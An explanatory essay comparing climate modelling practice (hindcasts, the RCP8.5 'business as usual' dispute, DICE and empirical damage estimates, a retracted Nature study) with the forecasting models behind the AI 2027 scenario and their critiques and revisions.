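Climate modellers routinely test their models with hindcasts, running them over a past period and comparing the results with what happened. Modellers sometimes adjust uncertain settings with the historical record in view, which weakens this test. Comparing old projections with the temperatures that followed is a harder test, because nobody could have tuned the models to temperatures that had yet to occur.

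*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues) compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with temperatures observed up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much, and three projected too little.

A projection can fail because the physics is wrong, or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, the researchers compared the warming per unit of forcing in each model with that in the real world. They expressed it as the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide:

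$$\text{Implied warming} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F},$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in human-caused forcing and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.8, but the forcing turned out to be only 1.2 and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The temperature projection was 50% too high. Yet both ratios are 0.5, and both imply 1.85°C per doubling, so the physics was fine.

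Measured by warming per unit of forcing, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. For example, the middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen and others projected too much warming overall, but about the right amount per unit of forcing.

Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made them too sensitive, but they also ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, so the errors partly cancelled. The comparison also covers only global average temperature, which has the longest and most accurate records, so it provides little evidence about regional rainfall.

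The assumptions about human activity were less accurate than the physics. In eight of the 17 projections, the projected forcing was significantly stronger or weaker than the actual forcing. This is discouraging for AI modellers, since they mostly want to project human activity.

### How a worst case came to be read as a forecast

Before the SSPs, climate modellers used four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs): 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. The numbers refer to radiative forcing in 2100, not degrees of warming. According to Gavin Schmidt's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), there was no time to build new scenarios, so researchers took pathways from the existing literature and left the social narratives for later. This let climate modellers start work at once. When the SSPs were ready, researchers combined the two systems, so "SSP5-8.5" means the fossil-fuelled narrative with a forcing of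 8.5.

RCP8.5 came out in 2011 as a high-end case, at roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, so continued growth did not seem far-fetched. But many people started calling it "business as usual", as if it were the expected outcome without climate action. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. This division of work had made it easy to use the greenhouse gas concentrations without looking at the coal consumption behind them.

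*Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, describes how researchers in the 1990s had already often used one high-emission scenario as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use the whole set. Schmidt adds that banks and consultants have treated more recent climate projections as real predictions.

Over the past decade, emissions have stayed much closer to RCP4.5 than to RCP8.5, and the new CMIP7 scenarios include no equivalent of RCP8.5. When Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same emulator, median warming in 2100 ranged from 1.5°C to 4.7°C in the old set and from 1.6°C to 3.3°C in the new one. The highest median fell because solar power, wind power and batteries became cheap, coal use levelled off and governments adopted climate policies. The lowest median rose because emissions did not start falling in 2020, as the lowest old scenario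 had assumed they would.

This range of emissions is narrower, but the climate's response to them is about as uncertain as before. Including that uncertainty, the new scenarios span 1.1°C to 4.4°C of warming. Warming also continues after 2100, and in the High scenario the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 is about 60%.

In May 2026, Donald Trump said that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC neither designs nor retires scenarios, and that RCP8.5 was never a forecast. A more serious dispute is whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible.

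Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, argues that the scenario was never plausible. Researchers chose the level of forcing first and then asked modellers to find a society that would produce it, which required an enormous return to coal. On this view, dropping the scenario corrects an old mistake and is little evidence about the effects of climate policy. Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that such a future was not implausible in 2010 but that changes in the world since then have made it implausible.

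Hausfather, Peters and Forster take a middle position. They doubt that a tripling of emissions by 2100 was ever particularly plausible, but think a doubling was possible. Published scenarios without new climate policy averaged about 3.5°C of warming in 2100, so they attribute about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between RCP8.5 and current policies to real progress. They stress that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

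The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Schmidt defends high-end scenarios because scientists need to know what happens in a much hotter world, however it gets there. To estimate conditions in a world 4°C warmer, the IPCC needed enough models to reach that temperature, and in practice enough did so only under SSP5-8.5. Lower emissions could lead to similar warming if the climate proves more sensitive than expected. Pielke, in a comment below Schmidt's post, agreed that extreme scenarios have legitimate exploratory uses.

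Pielke's objection seems to matter most for studies that rely on the scenario's assumptions about society. An ice sheet responds to heat whether or not the coal assumptions are credible, but an estimate of economic losses in 2100 "under business as usual" depends on the scenario being a realistic continuation of current trends. Labelling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was a mistake even if the scenario was plausible in 2011.

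### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

Van Vuuren and colleagues require only that a scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood isn't negligible. They expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between, because both are close to the limits of plausibility, but they don't assign probabilities. Probabilities for emissions would depend on choices and judgments that researchers in the field don't widely share. Modellers have also resisted assigning them because they fear it would make scenarios look like predictions.

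The history of RCP8.5 suggests that when scenarios come without probabilities, readers who want to know what to expect will pick one themselves, and may pick badly. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, add that investors need probabilities. An asset's value depends on its expected future income, which nobody can calculate from a list of possibilities alone.

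They estimate the probabilities in two ways. The first starts from the carbon prices that economists recommend and lowers them by the amount that governments have fallen short of such advice. The second assumes that the world is very unlikely to spend more on cutting emissions than on health care (about 8–10% of global output), and that prices in today's carbon markets show how hard governments are trying. It then uses the probability distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond that. Both methods give similar results, with median warming of about 2.75°C in 2100, a 35–40% chance of exceeding 3°C, and at most a few per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C.

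Rebonato and colleagues find the agreement reassuring, but the two methods agree partly because they use the same limits on spending and the same model of the climate and economy. Both also assume that present policy is a good guide to future policy. The 35–40% figure is therefore itself a projection, and it is useful as long as it is reported with that assumption.

Counting scenarios does not remove the need for such assumptions. For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC received more than 2,000 global scenarios from modelling teams, and nearly 1,700 passed its basic checks. Even if two-thirds of those stayed below some temperature, that share alone would not justify calling the outcome "likely".

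In *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, Nappo explains why this would be wrong. A random sample gives every member of a population a known chance of selection, but the IPCC collected whatever scenarios teams chose to submit. These came from only about two dozen models, some of which share parts of their design. Teams could submit as many scenarios as they liked, so a project that submitted fifty variants of one climate target would count fifty times. More than 90% of the 1,202 scenarios for which the IPCC had assessed the climate outcome also used the same social assumptions, SSP2, according to Meinshausen, Schleussner and colleagues (2024) in *A perspective on the next generation of Earth system model scenarios*. The average therefore reflects what researchers have been studying and does not directly measure what is probable.

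This also weakens the estimate of 0.7°C of progress, which starts from an average of published scenarios. But Hausfather, Peters and Forster have some independent support, because before the Paris Agreement the International Energy Agency and the research group Climate Action Tracker projected 3.5–3.6°C of warming.

A collection like this can still be informative. None of the scenarios that met the 1.5°C target had emissions peaking after 2025. Many teams had explored delayed action, so their failure to find a route with a later peak is decent evidence that there wasn't an easy one. CMIP controls its collection more tightly by fixing the experiments and limiting how much any one model can contribute.

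### What makes the chain possible

Carbon and energy are conserved, which helps modellers at every link after the economy. A tonne of carbon that leaves a power station must end up in the air, the oceans, or the land and the things living on it. If a model omits some of it, the totals won't add up and modellers can look for the mistake. Models of AI have no comparable constraint. The same amount of compute can go into designing a drug or writing spam, and no physical law fixes how many jobs it will affect.

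Radiative forcing also gives the disciplines a common unit. Methane, soot and carbon dioxide work in different ways, but modellers can express each one's effect in watts per square metre and add them up. *Scenarios* calls forcing a "common currency" between the people who model emissions and the people who model the climate. Carbon dioxide also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so climate modellers don't need to know who emitted it or why. This is why the economists can give them so little information. AI's effects depend heavily on who controls a system and what they use it for, so a single total would leave out much of what the next modeller needs.

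Climate records also go back further than AI records. FaIR's historical emissions data start in 1750, and climate scientists measure warming against the average temperature for 1850–1900. METR's measurements of AI time horizons cover systems released since 2019. They track capability, and there is no similarly long series for how people use it.

Several institutions coordinate this work. Integrated assessment modellers founded a consortium to coordinate their scenarios, and an institute in Austria hosts their shared database. For a few years, many of these modellers met almost every other month. CMIP supplies common input files and timetables, and the IPCC sets a common deadline. Schmidt thinks the system is too slow and that, with proper funding, scenarios could be updated every year. AI researchers would need even more frequent updates, but they could adopt this kind of coordination without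 waiting for a better theory, because several teams can run the same scenario even when they disagree about how AI affects the economy.

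## How climate economists estimate harm to society

Climate modelling gets less reliable as it moves from physical effects to social ones. For the Medium scenario, projected warming in 2100 ranges from 2.2°C to 3.9°C, less than a factor of two. Estimates of how much income the world would lose at around 3°C range from about 2% to more than 50%. AI modellers would most need to estimate social effects, because nearly everything people want to know about AI's impact concerns jobs, incomes and politics.

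### DICE and its damage function

The most widely used model for this step is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the American economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, present the 2023 edition. It treats the world as a single economy that makes a single good. In each five-year period, people use labour and capital to produce output, and they emit greenhouse gases in the process. A simplified climate model turns the emissions into warming, and the warming takes away part of the output:

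$$Q = (1-\Lambda)(1-\Omega)\,A K^{0.3} L^{0.7}$$

Here $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $A$ is productivity, $\Lambda$ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions and $\Omega$ is the share lost to climate damage. People consume or invest what remains, so damage in one period also leaves less capital for the next. GATE, a model linking AI investment to economic growth, has a broadly similar design.

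DICE is a cost–benefit model that finds the path of investment and emission cuts that gives people the greatest welfare over time. The detailed energy models behind the emissions scenarios instead take the policy or target as given, and most of them put no price on the damage from warming. DICE's cost of replacing the last fossil fuels, $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050, is the median from a group of such models.

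All of the harm enters DICE through one short equation, its damage function:

$$\Omega = \psi\,T^2$$

The DICE model estimates the fraction of world output lost to warming as $\psi T^2$, where $T$ is warming since 1765 in °C. In the 2023 edition, Barrage and Nordhaus set $\psi$ at 0.003467, so the loss at 3°C is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1% of world output. The 2016 edition gave a loss of 8.5% at 6°C, the lower of two figures that Kowalewski and van Bommel (2024) quote in a critical magazine article. That implies a coefficient of 0.085 ÷ 36, or 0.00236, and a loss of 2.1% at 3°C. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* gives the same 2.1% for an earlier version of DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the new coefficient as almost twice the old one, but by these figures it is about 1.5 times as large.

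Even the newer estimate, a loss of 3.1%, is small compared with expected growth. An economy growing by 2% a year would make up that loss in about a year and a half.

Barrage and Nordhaus reach the 3.1% by adding 1.6 percentage points from a survey of published damage studies, 1 point from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 points based on their own judgment, mainly for harm that nobody has quantified reliably. Almost half of the total comes from outside the surveyed studies. Those studies generally omit extreme weather, biodiversity loss and social unrest, so DICE has no explicit estimate of the kind of political reaction that would matter in a model of AI.

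### Disputes over DICE

Squaring the temperature to estimate damage is convenient, but economic theory doesn't require it. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, make the same point about statistical estimates of how temperature affects income. Suppose two economists agree that 3°C of warming would reduce output by 3.1%, but one squares the temperature and the other raises it to the fourth power. Their estimates at 2°C would be 1.4% and 0.6%, a difference too small to detect in economic records, but at 6°C they would be 12.5% and 50%.

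Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on using their damage function for large temperature increases. They calibrated it for 1°C to 4°C, and their scenarios stay in that range for the first hundred years. This is a fair defence of using the function for ordinary policy choices, but it doesn't cover the worst cases, which worry critics most. The economist Nicholas Stern, quoted by Kowalewski and van Bommel, expects 6°C of warming to bring deaths on a huge scale, the migration of billions of people and severe conflict. Those outcomes are hard to reconcile with the function's estimate that 6°C would reduce output by one-eighth.

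Another complaint concerns tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, changes abruptly or irreversibly. Dietz, Rising, Stoerk and Wagner estimated the economic cost of tipping points in a 2021 study. Barrage and Nordhaus use that study to add a loss of 1% of world output at 3°C, which is about a third of DICE's total damage at that temperature.

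DICE spreads the loss from tipping points along the same smooth curve, although the actual loss would come suddenly. This is defensible as an average, because if nobody knows where a threshold lies, the expected loss rises gradually with temperature. But an expected loss of 1% could mean a certain loss of 1% or a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20%, and a cautious government would treat these differently. Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel-winning economist, has complained that Nordhaus does not properly account for extreme risk or deep uncertainty.

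Discounting, which gives less weight to costs further in the future, has an even larger effect on the results. Barrage and Nordhaus start with a rate of 4.5% a year, which falls over time. The starting rate adds a 2% return on safe investments to half of the 5% premium that investors earn for taking risks, because they assume that climate investments carry about half the risk of the wider economy. The table shows the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, when DICE uses a constant rate instead.

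| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in 80 years | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2 | $32 |
| 4% | $4 | $49 |
| 3% | $9 | $87 |
| 2% | $21 | $176 |
| 1% | $45 | $485 |

The physics and the damage function are the same in every row. Critics such as Stern object that high discount rates give very little weight to harm to future generations. Barrage and Nordhaus reply that they choose rates to match market returns. They also find that different models largely agree at the same rate. At 2%, DICE's $176 is close to the $185 that Rennert and colleagues (2022) report in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. More climate evidence cannot settle how much weight future people deserve, so modellers can only show what follows from each choice. An AI model that compared early gains with later harm would face the same problem.

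Critics also object that DICE idealises the economy. In its cost–benefit optimum, every country charges the same carbon price from 2025, and nobody wastes money on inefficient policies. Barrage and Nordhaus call these assumptions "highly optimistic" and use the result as a benchmark. They argue that a model need not replicate the world, and that a simple one can show the trade-off between present and future consumption more clearly.

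DICE is good for finding out which assumptions matter, but its exact optimum deserves little trust. Its own results support this view. The optimum allows 2.6°C of warming by 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. It is worth $120 trillion more than current policies, and holding warming to 2°C is worth $107 trillion more. The gap between the optimum and the 2°C limit is only about 0.2% of the total value of future consumption. The 2°C limit also passes the cost–benefit test with a 2% discount rate, or with an alternative damage function that puts the loss from 3°C of warming at 9%.

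### Estimates from past temperatures

Since about 2012, many economists have estimated damage directly from historical records. They usually compare each country's warmer years with its cooler ones, after removing the effects of anything that affected all countries at once, such as a global recession. They then apply the measured relationship between temperature and damage to future warming.

The estimated harm depends heavily on whether a hotter climate lowers the level of income or its rate of growth, as *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) explains. Suppose a permanent rise in temperature lowers an economy's output by 0.5%. If only the level is affected, income is still 0.5% lower after 75 years. If growth instead falls from 2% to 1.5% a year, the losses compound, and income is 31% lower after 75 years. Growth effects compound so strongly that *Robustness to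 Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), which runs several damage functions side by side, caps any country's gains at 500% of its income.

In *Climate determinism reborn*, Tol (2025) objects to the growth version because, if the growth rate depends on the level of temperature, a country's climate affects its growth permanently, whatever its institutions or technology. He reports that economists who rebuilt these estimates within a standard growth model found much smaller effects.

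An estimate of very large losses doesn't require assuming that warming slows long-run growth. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024, revised 2026) assume that warming affects only the level of income, but still find that each permanent 1°C of warming lowers world output by more than 20%. Earlier studies had mostly found 1–3%.

The difference arises because Bilal and Känzig use global temperature. Other economists remove everything that affects all countries in a given year, including any damage from a warmer planet as a whole. Bilal and Känzig keep that shared effect, and track world income for ten years after unexpected rises or falls in global temperature from causes such as volcanoes and El Niño. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a rise scaled to 1°C lowers income per person by up to 14% after six years (95% confidence interval 6–22%). Because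 such a rise partly fades, they convert the result into the effect of a permanent rise.

In "The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change: Global vs. Local Temperature", Bilal and Känzig argue that droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on oceans and air far beyond any one country, and that these extremes account for about half of global temperature's effect on economic output. They estimate a social cost of carbon of more than $1,200 per tonne using global temperature, compared with $149 using national temperatures in the same model. Their growth model is about as simple as DICE, so most of this eightfold gap comes from the evidence about damage.

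Bilal and Känzig project a loss of 53% (confidence interval 29–77%) if warming reaches 3°C by 2100, which is 2°C above their 2024 starting point. DICE's damage function gives a loss of 2.8% for the same 2°C. Both figures are relative to a world without the extra warming. Bilal told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that people might still be richer in 2100 than today. For example, if income would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a 53% loss would leave it at roughly double today's level.

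A drawback of using global temperature is that sixty years of data provide only sixty observations, and other worldwide events can easily coincide with temperature changes. Bilal and Känzig control for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and say that their result holds without El Niño years and in shorter periods. According to *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, a strongly critical commentary by Pielke Jr., Curtin and Burgess tried to reproduce the result and found it sensitive both to leaving out El Niño years and to the period used. An earlier version of Bilal and Känzig's paper put the loss at 12% per 1°C. Much of the increase since then may reflect a change in what the headline figure measures, because 12% is close to the peak effect of a temporary rise in temperature.

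### Testing damage functions against growth

If Bilal and Känzig are right, world income per person would be more than 20% higher today without the warming since 1960. They say nobody noticed the losses because they built up slowly amid ordinary economic fluctuations.

In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) looked for economic losses from climate change using five-year growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF's forecasters did not systematically allow for climate change, so their forecasts can stand in for growth without it. The researchers adjusted the forecasts with each of nine damage functions and checked whether the adjusted forecasts were closer to actual growth between 2011 and 2019.

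The unadjusted forecasts missed by an average of 6.25% of starting income. DICE's function reduced the error by 0.06 percentage points, and the best function reduced it by 0.36. Bilal and Känzig's function increased the error by 0.25 points and implied large losses in countries such as Canada and Japan that didn't fit their actual growth. But the function improved the forecasts of total growth over the full five years.

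This is useful evidence against very large immediate losses, but weak evidence about the smaller estimates. IMF forecasts tend to be too optimistic, so any function that predicts losses everywhere will look better than it should. Correcting for the average optimism alone reduced the error by 0.56 points, more than any damage function did. The world also warmed by only about 0.2°C between 2014 and 2019. For that much warming, DICE implies a loss of about 0.14% of output, less than a fortieth of the typical forecast error. A hindcast of AI's economic effects would have the same problem as long as those effects are small compared with ordinary forecasting errors.

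### The retracted *Nature* estimate

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research projected in *Nature* that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, at a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. A network of central banks and financial supervisors soon used the paper to update its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

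Retraction Watch (2025) reports that *Nature* corrected some misprinted data in the paper in July 2024. In August 2025, the journal published a critique of the paper's projection for 2100, a 62% loss, which was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. The critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan, and excluding that country made the estimate similar to earlier ones. A week later, Christof Schötz argued that the paper had understated its uncertainty, and that correcting this properly would make the results statistically insignificant.

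Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and changed their data and method. Their new estimate of mid-century damage was 17%, and the chance that damage would outweigh the cost of preventing it fell from 99% to 91%, according to The Independent. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says the researchers will submit a new version for peer review.

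The estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but because the method changed along with the data, the small drop doesn't show that the original method would have given a similar result with better data. Schötz also thinks the revision still understates the uncertainty, because it allows for links between neighbouring regions but ignores many between distant regions in the same economic zone. The researchers reply that these links weaken with distance.

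The retraction followed specific errors, so it does not show that every statistical estimate is equally flawed. But other researchers have found similar fragility without any faulty data. Newell and colleagues tried 800 plausible versions of the relationship between temperature and income, and Emmerling and colleagues note that tests of predictive accuracy can hardly distinguish between such versions. Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that this kind of data cannot solve the problem. The relationship varies between places and changes as countries grow richer and adapt, so economists have to assume away much of that variation to estimate it. Curtin and Burgess do not deny that warming causes economic harm.

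Trade makes the problem worse, because a drought in one country can raise prices or cut sales in another. Astier and colleagues (2026) show that if economists allow each country's weather to affect every country's income, they have more effects to estimate than data points. With 173 countries, for example, there are 29,929 possible effects, but sixty years of data supply only 10,380 observations. Economists therefore assume that most spillovers are zero or follow a simple pattern, but Astier and colleagues find these assumptions hard to test and unlikely to hold between trading partners. Anyone estimating how AI's effects spread between countries would have the same problem, with far fewer years of data.

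### The missing feedback

In DICE, climate damage leaves less to invest, so the economy shrinks and later emissions fall. Most of the detailed models that produce emissions scenarios lack this feedback. They take economic growth as given, as Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers explain in *Climate Impacts in Scenarios* (2026). A heatwave in such a model may reduce harvests or labour productivity without changing the size of the economy as a whole.

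This could distort both ends of the range of scenarios. In high-emission scenarios, damage might slow the economy enough to reduce emissions. In low-emission scenarios, fires and droughts might kill some of the forests that are supposed to absorb carbon.

The importance of the first effect depends on the damage function. The High scenario reaches a median of 3.3°C in 2100. If emissions fell in proportion to output, the losses estimated by DICE's damage function would reduce emissions by about 4% that year, which would hardly change the scenario. Losses like those Bilal and Känzig estimate would cut emissions by about half.

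Adding the loop is also technically difficult. Some detailed models optimise the whole century at once, as if everyone knew the future, which suits gradual warming but makes sudden floods and droughts hard to represent. Others, such as IMAGE, move forward step by step, so they can represent unexpected disasters but not defences built in advance. Many disasters are also too local and brief for models that divide the world into large regions and advance several years at a time. For some effects, such as migration and crime, researchers often lack the data or don't understand the causes well enough to model them.

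Tebaldi and colleagues propose a model intercomparison that would add the feedback in stages. Each team would first put the same damage functions, with a central estimate and upper and lower bounds, into its own model and use the temperatures from a run without damage. This would be slightly inconsistent, since lower emissions would mean less warming, but it would show with little effort whether the feedback matters. If emissions changed significantly, the teams would recalculate the temperature during each run, so that damage, emissions and warming affected one another. They would also keep producing scenarios without the feedback for comparison.

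A parallel set of experiments would replace the single damage function with separate effects on water, crops, labour productivity and energy. Tebaldi and colleagues suggest starting with the effects that depend most directly on the physical climate, because they expect uncertainty to grow as the models add effects that depend more on society.

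## AI 2027 and the models behind it

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a single story accompanied by models. It describes AI taking over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and soon becoming superintelligent, meaning far better than people at virtually all mental work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story in April 2025 with five research supplements, including ones on compute, timelines and the speed of takeoff (how fast AI improves once it automates its own development).

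Unlike the GO-Science and CFG scenarios, AI 2027 is partly a forecast, because Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed to predict accurately. They set it in 2027 because they considered that the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, though they thought it would more likely than not arrive later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events had roughly a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept the earlier dates, partly to avoid the bother of changing them.

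### From task length to automated research

The timelines supplement has drawn the most scrutiny. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI agent that meets two conditions. It finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

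Their simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons, using the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. In March 2025 that length was 15 minutes. Nobody had measured what horizon a superhuman coder would need, so each forecaster guessed. Jurkovic chose about six weeks of working time. Lifland thought six months of real work would be enough, but raised this to ten years to allow for the limitations of METR's tests, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

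They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the last, $n$ doublings take

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

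Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, and going to six weeks takes about ten. Counting from March 2025, the middle estimates give these dates:

| Growth curve | Six weeks (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Superexponential | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The model then brings the dates forward, because better AI speeds up AI research. Lifland assumed that AI made software research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. The model also adds a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems internally than they release. With these adjustments, Lifland's middle estimates are September 2028 for exponential growth and January 2027 for superexponential growth.

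Lifland and Jurkovic estimated probabilities by drawing most of the uncertain inputs at random and running the calculation thousands of times. They used lognormal distributions, in which a value at least double the median is as likely as one at most half of it. Lifland's inputs gave a median of August 2027 and an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

Their preferred method starts when AI "saturates" RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, by roughly matching the best human score. It then adds up the months of progress, at the 2024 pace, needed to cross each remaining gap, rather than using one very long time horizon to represent everything a real engineer does. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

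| Remaining gap | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range of dates for saturating RE-Bench, so their estimates of these gaps explain much of the difference between Lifland's median of 2028 and FutureSearch's of 2032. Most of these estimates were guesses about technology that did not yet exist. To estimate the gap for work without feedback, Lifland multiplied three rough ranges with help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, got 0.8 to 45 months, and accepted the result because it seemed about right.

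### The titotal critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long review of the model and its code. The review focuses more on the model's structure than on the forecasters' individual guesses.

Critics objected mainly to the superexponential curve. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

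In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the curve ties the speed of doubling to how capable AI already is. It also defends letting the horizon reach infinity, on the grounds that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

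That argument seems sound, but it doesn't show when the curve bends or how sharply, and the forecast depends on both. The original model treated the 10% as certain. The project later adopted a middle estimate of 8%, and that change alone moves the point where the curve reaches infinity from 45 to 56 months. When Lifland compared the difficulty of different tasks without looking at what his answers would imply, he got about 7% for going from hours to weeks and 30% for going from weeks to years.

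titotal also ran the model backwards, much as climate scientists run hindcasts. For 2022 it gave a research speed of about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down. The cause turned out to be a bug. Halfway to superhuman coders, the code made research 3.06 times as fast, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing it delayed the median by nine months. The repaired superexponential curve also matched past time horizons much better, which the project attributes largely to luck, because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

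Two other complaints concerned presentation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used saturation dates that the forecasters chose by judgment. The team had also publicised a graph of growing time horizons that did not come from the model. The team defends adjusting a fitted curve by judgment, but it clarified the write-up and apologised for the graph.

titotal then drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring certain points. They put superhuman coders anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The project liked this part of the critique and agreed with it.

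The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Together with a few smaller changes, their corrections moved Lifland's median date for superhuman coders in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of such coders by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project considers this a normal revision in a young field and says modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to make some assumption about AI, even if only by ignoring it. titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests, since a robust plan has to cover an outcome with a 30% probability.

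### A new model and shifting dates

At the end of 2025 the project released the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It tracks "effective compute", which counts an improvement in software as if it were extra training compute. The model uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute is needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff.

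The model then tracks "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI that matches the best human researcher at this is a Superhuman AI Researcher and can do AI research without people. Whether progress then explodes depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the middle estimates it does not, and taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of runs the doublings get faster.

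The takeoff supplement had been cruder. It estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time to account for an assumed speed-up from AI.

With Lifland's middle estimates and superexponential growth, the new model moved the forecast arrival of superhuman coders from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller boost to research before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in compute and staff, and treating the compute needed for experiments as a limit, added a year each. Updated estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow, added the last year. The team says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. Most of the shift therefore reflected structural uncertainty, which the thousands of random runs had barely covered. Lifland had adjusted for it himself, choosing an overall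 median of 2030 when the preferred model gave 2028.

During 2026 the dates moved earlier again.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

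Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had already reached mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added company revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up a company's programmers) as alternatives to time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They prefer uplift because it is easier to say how much of it an Automated Coder would require.

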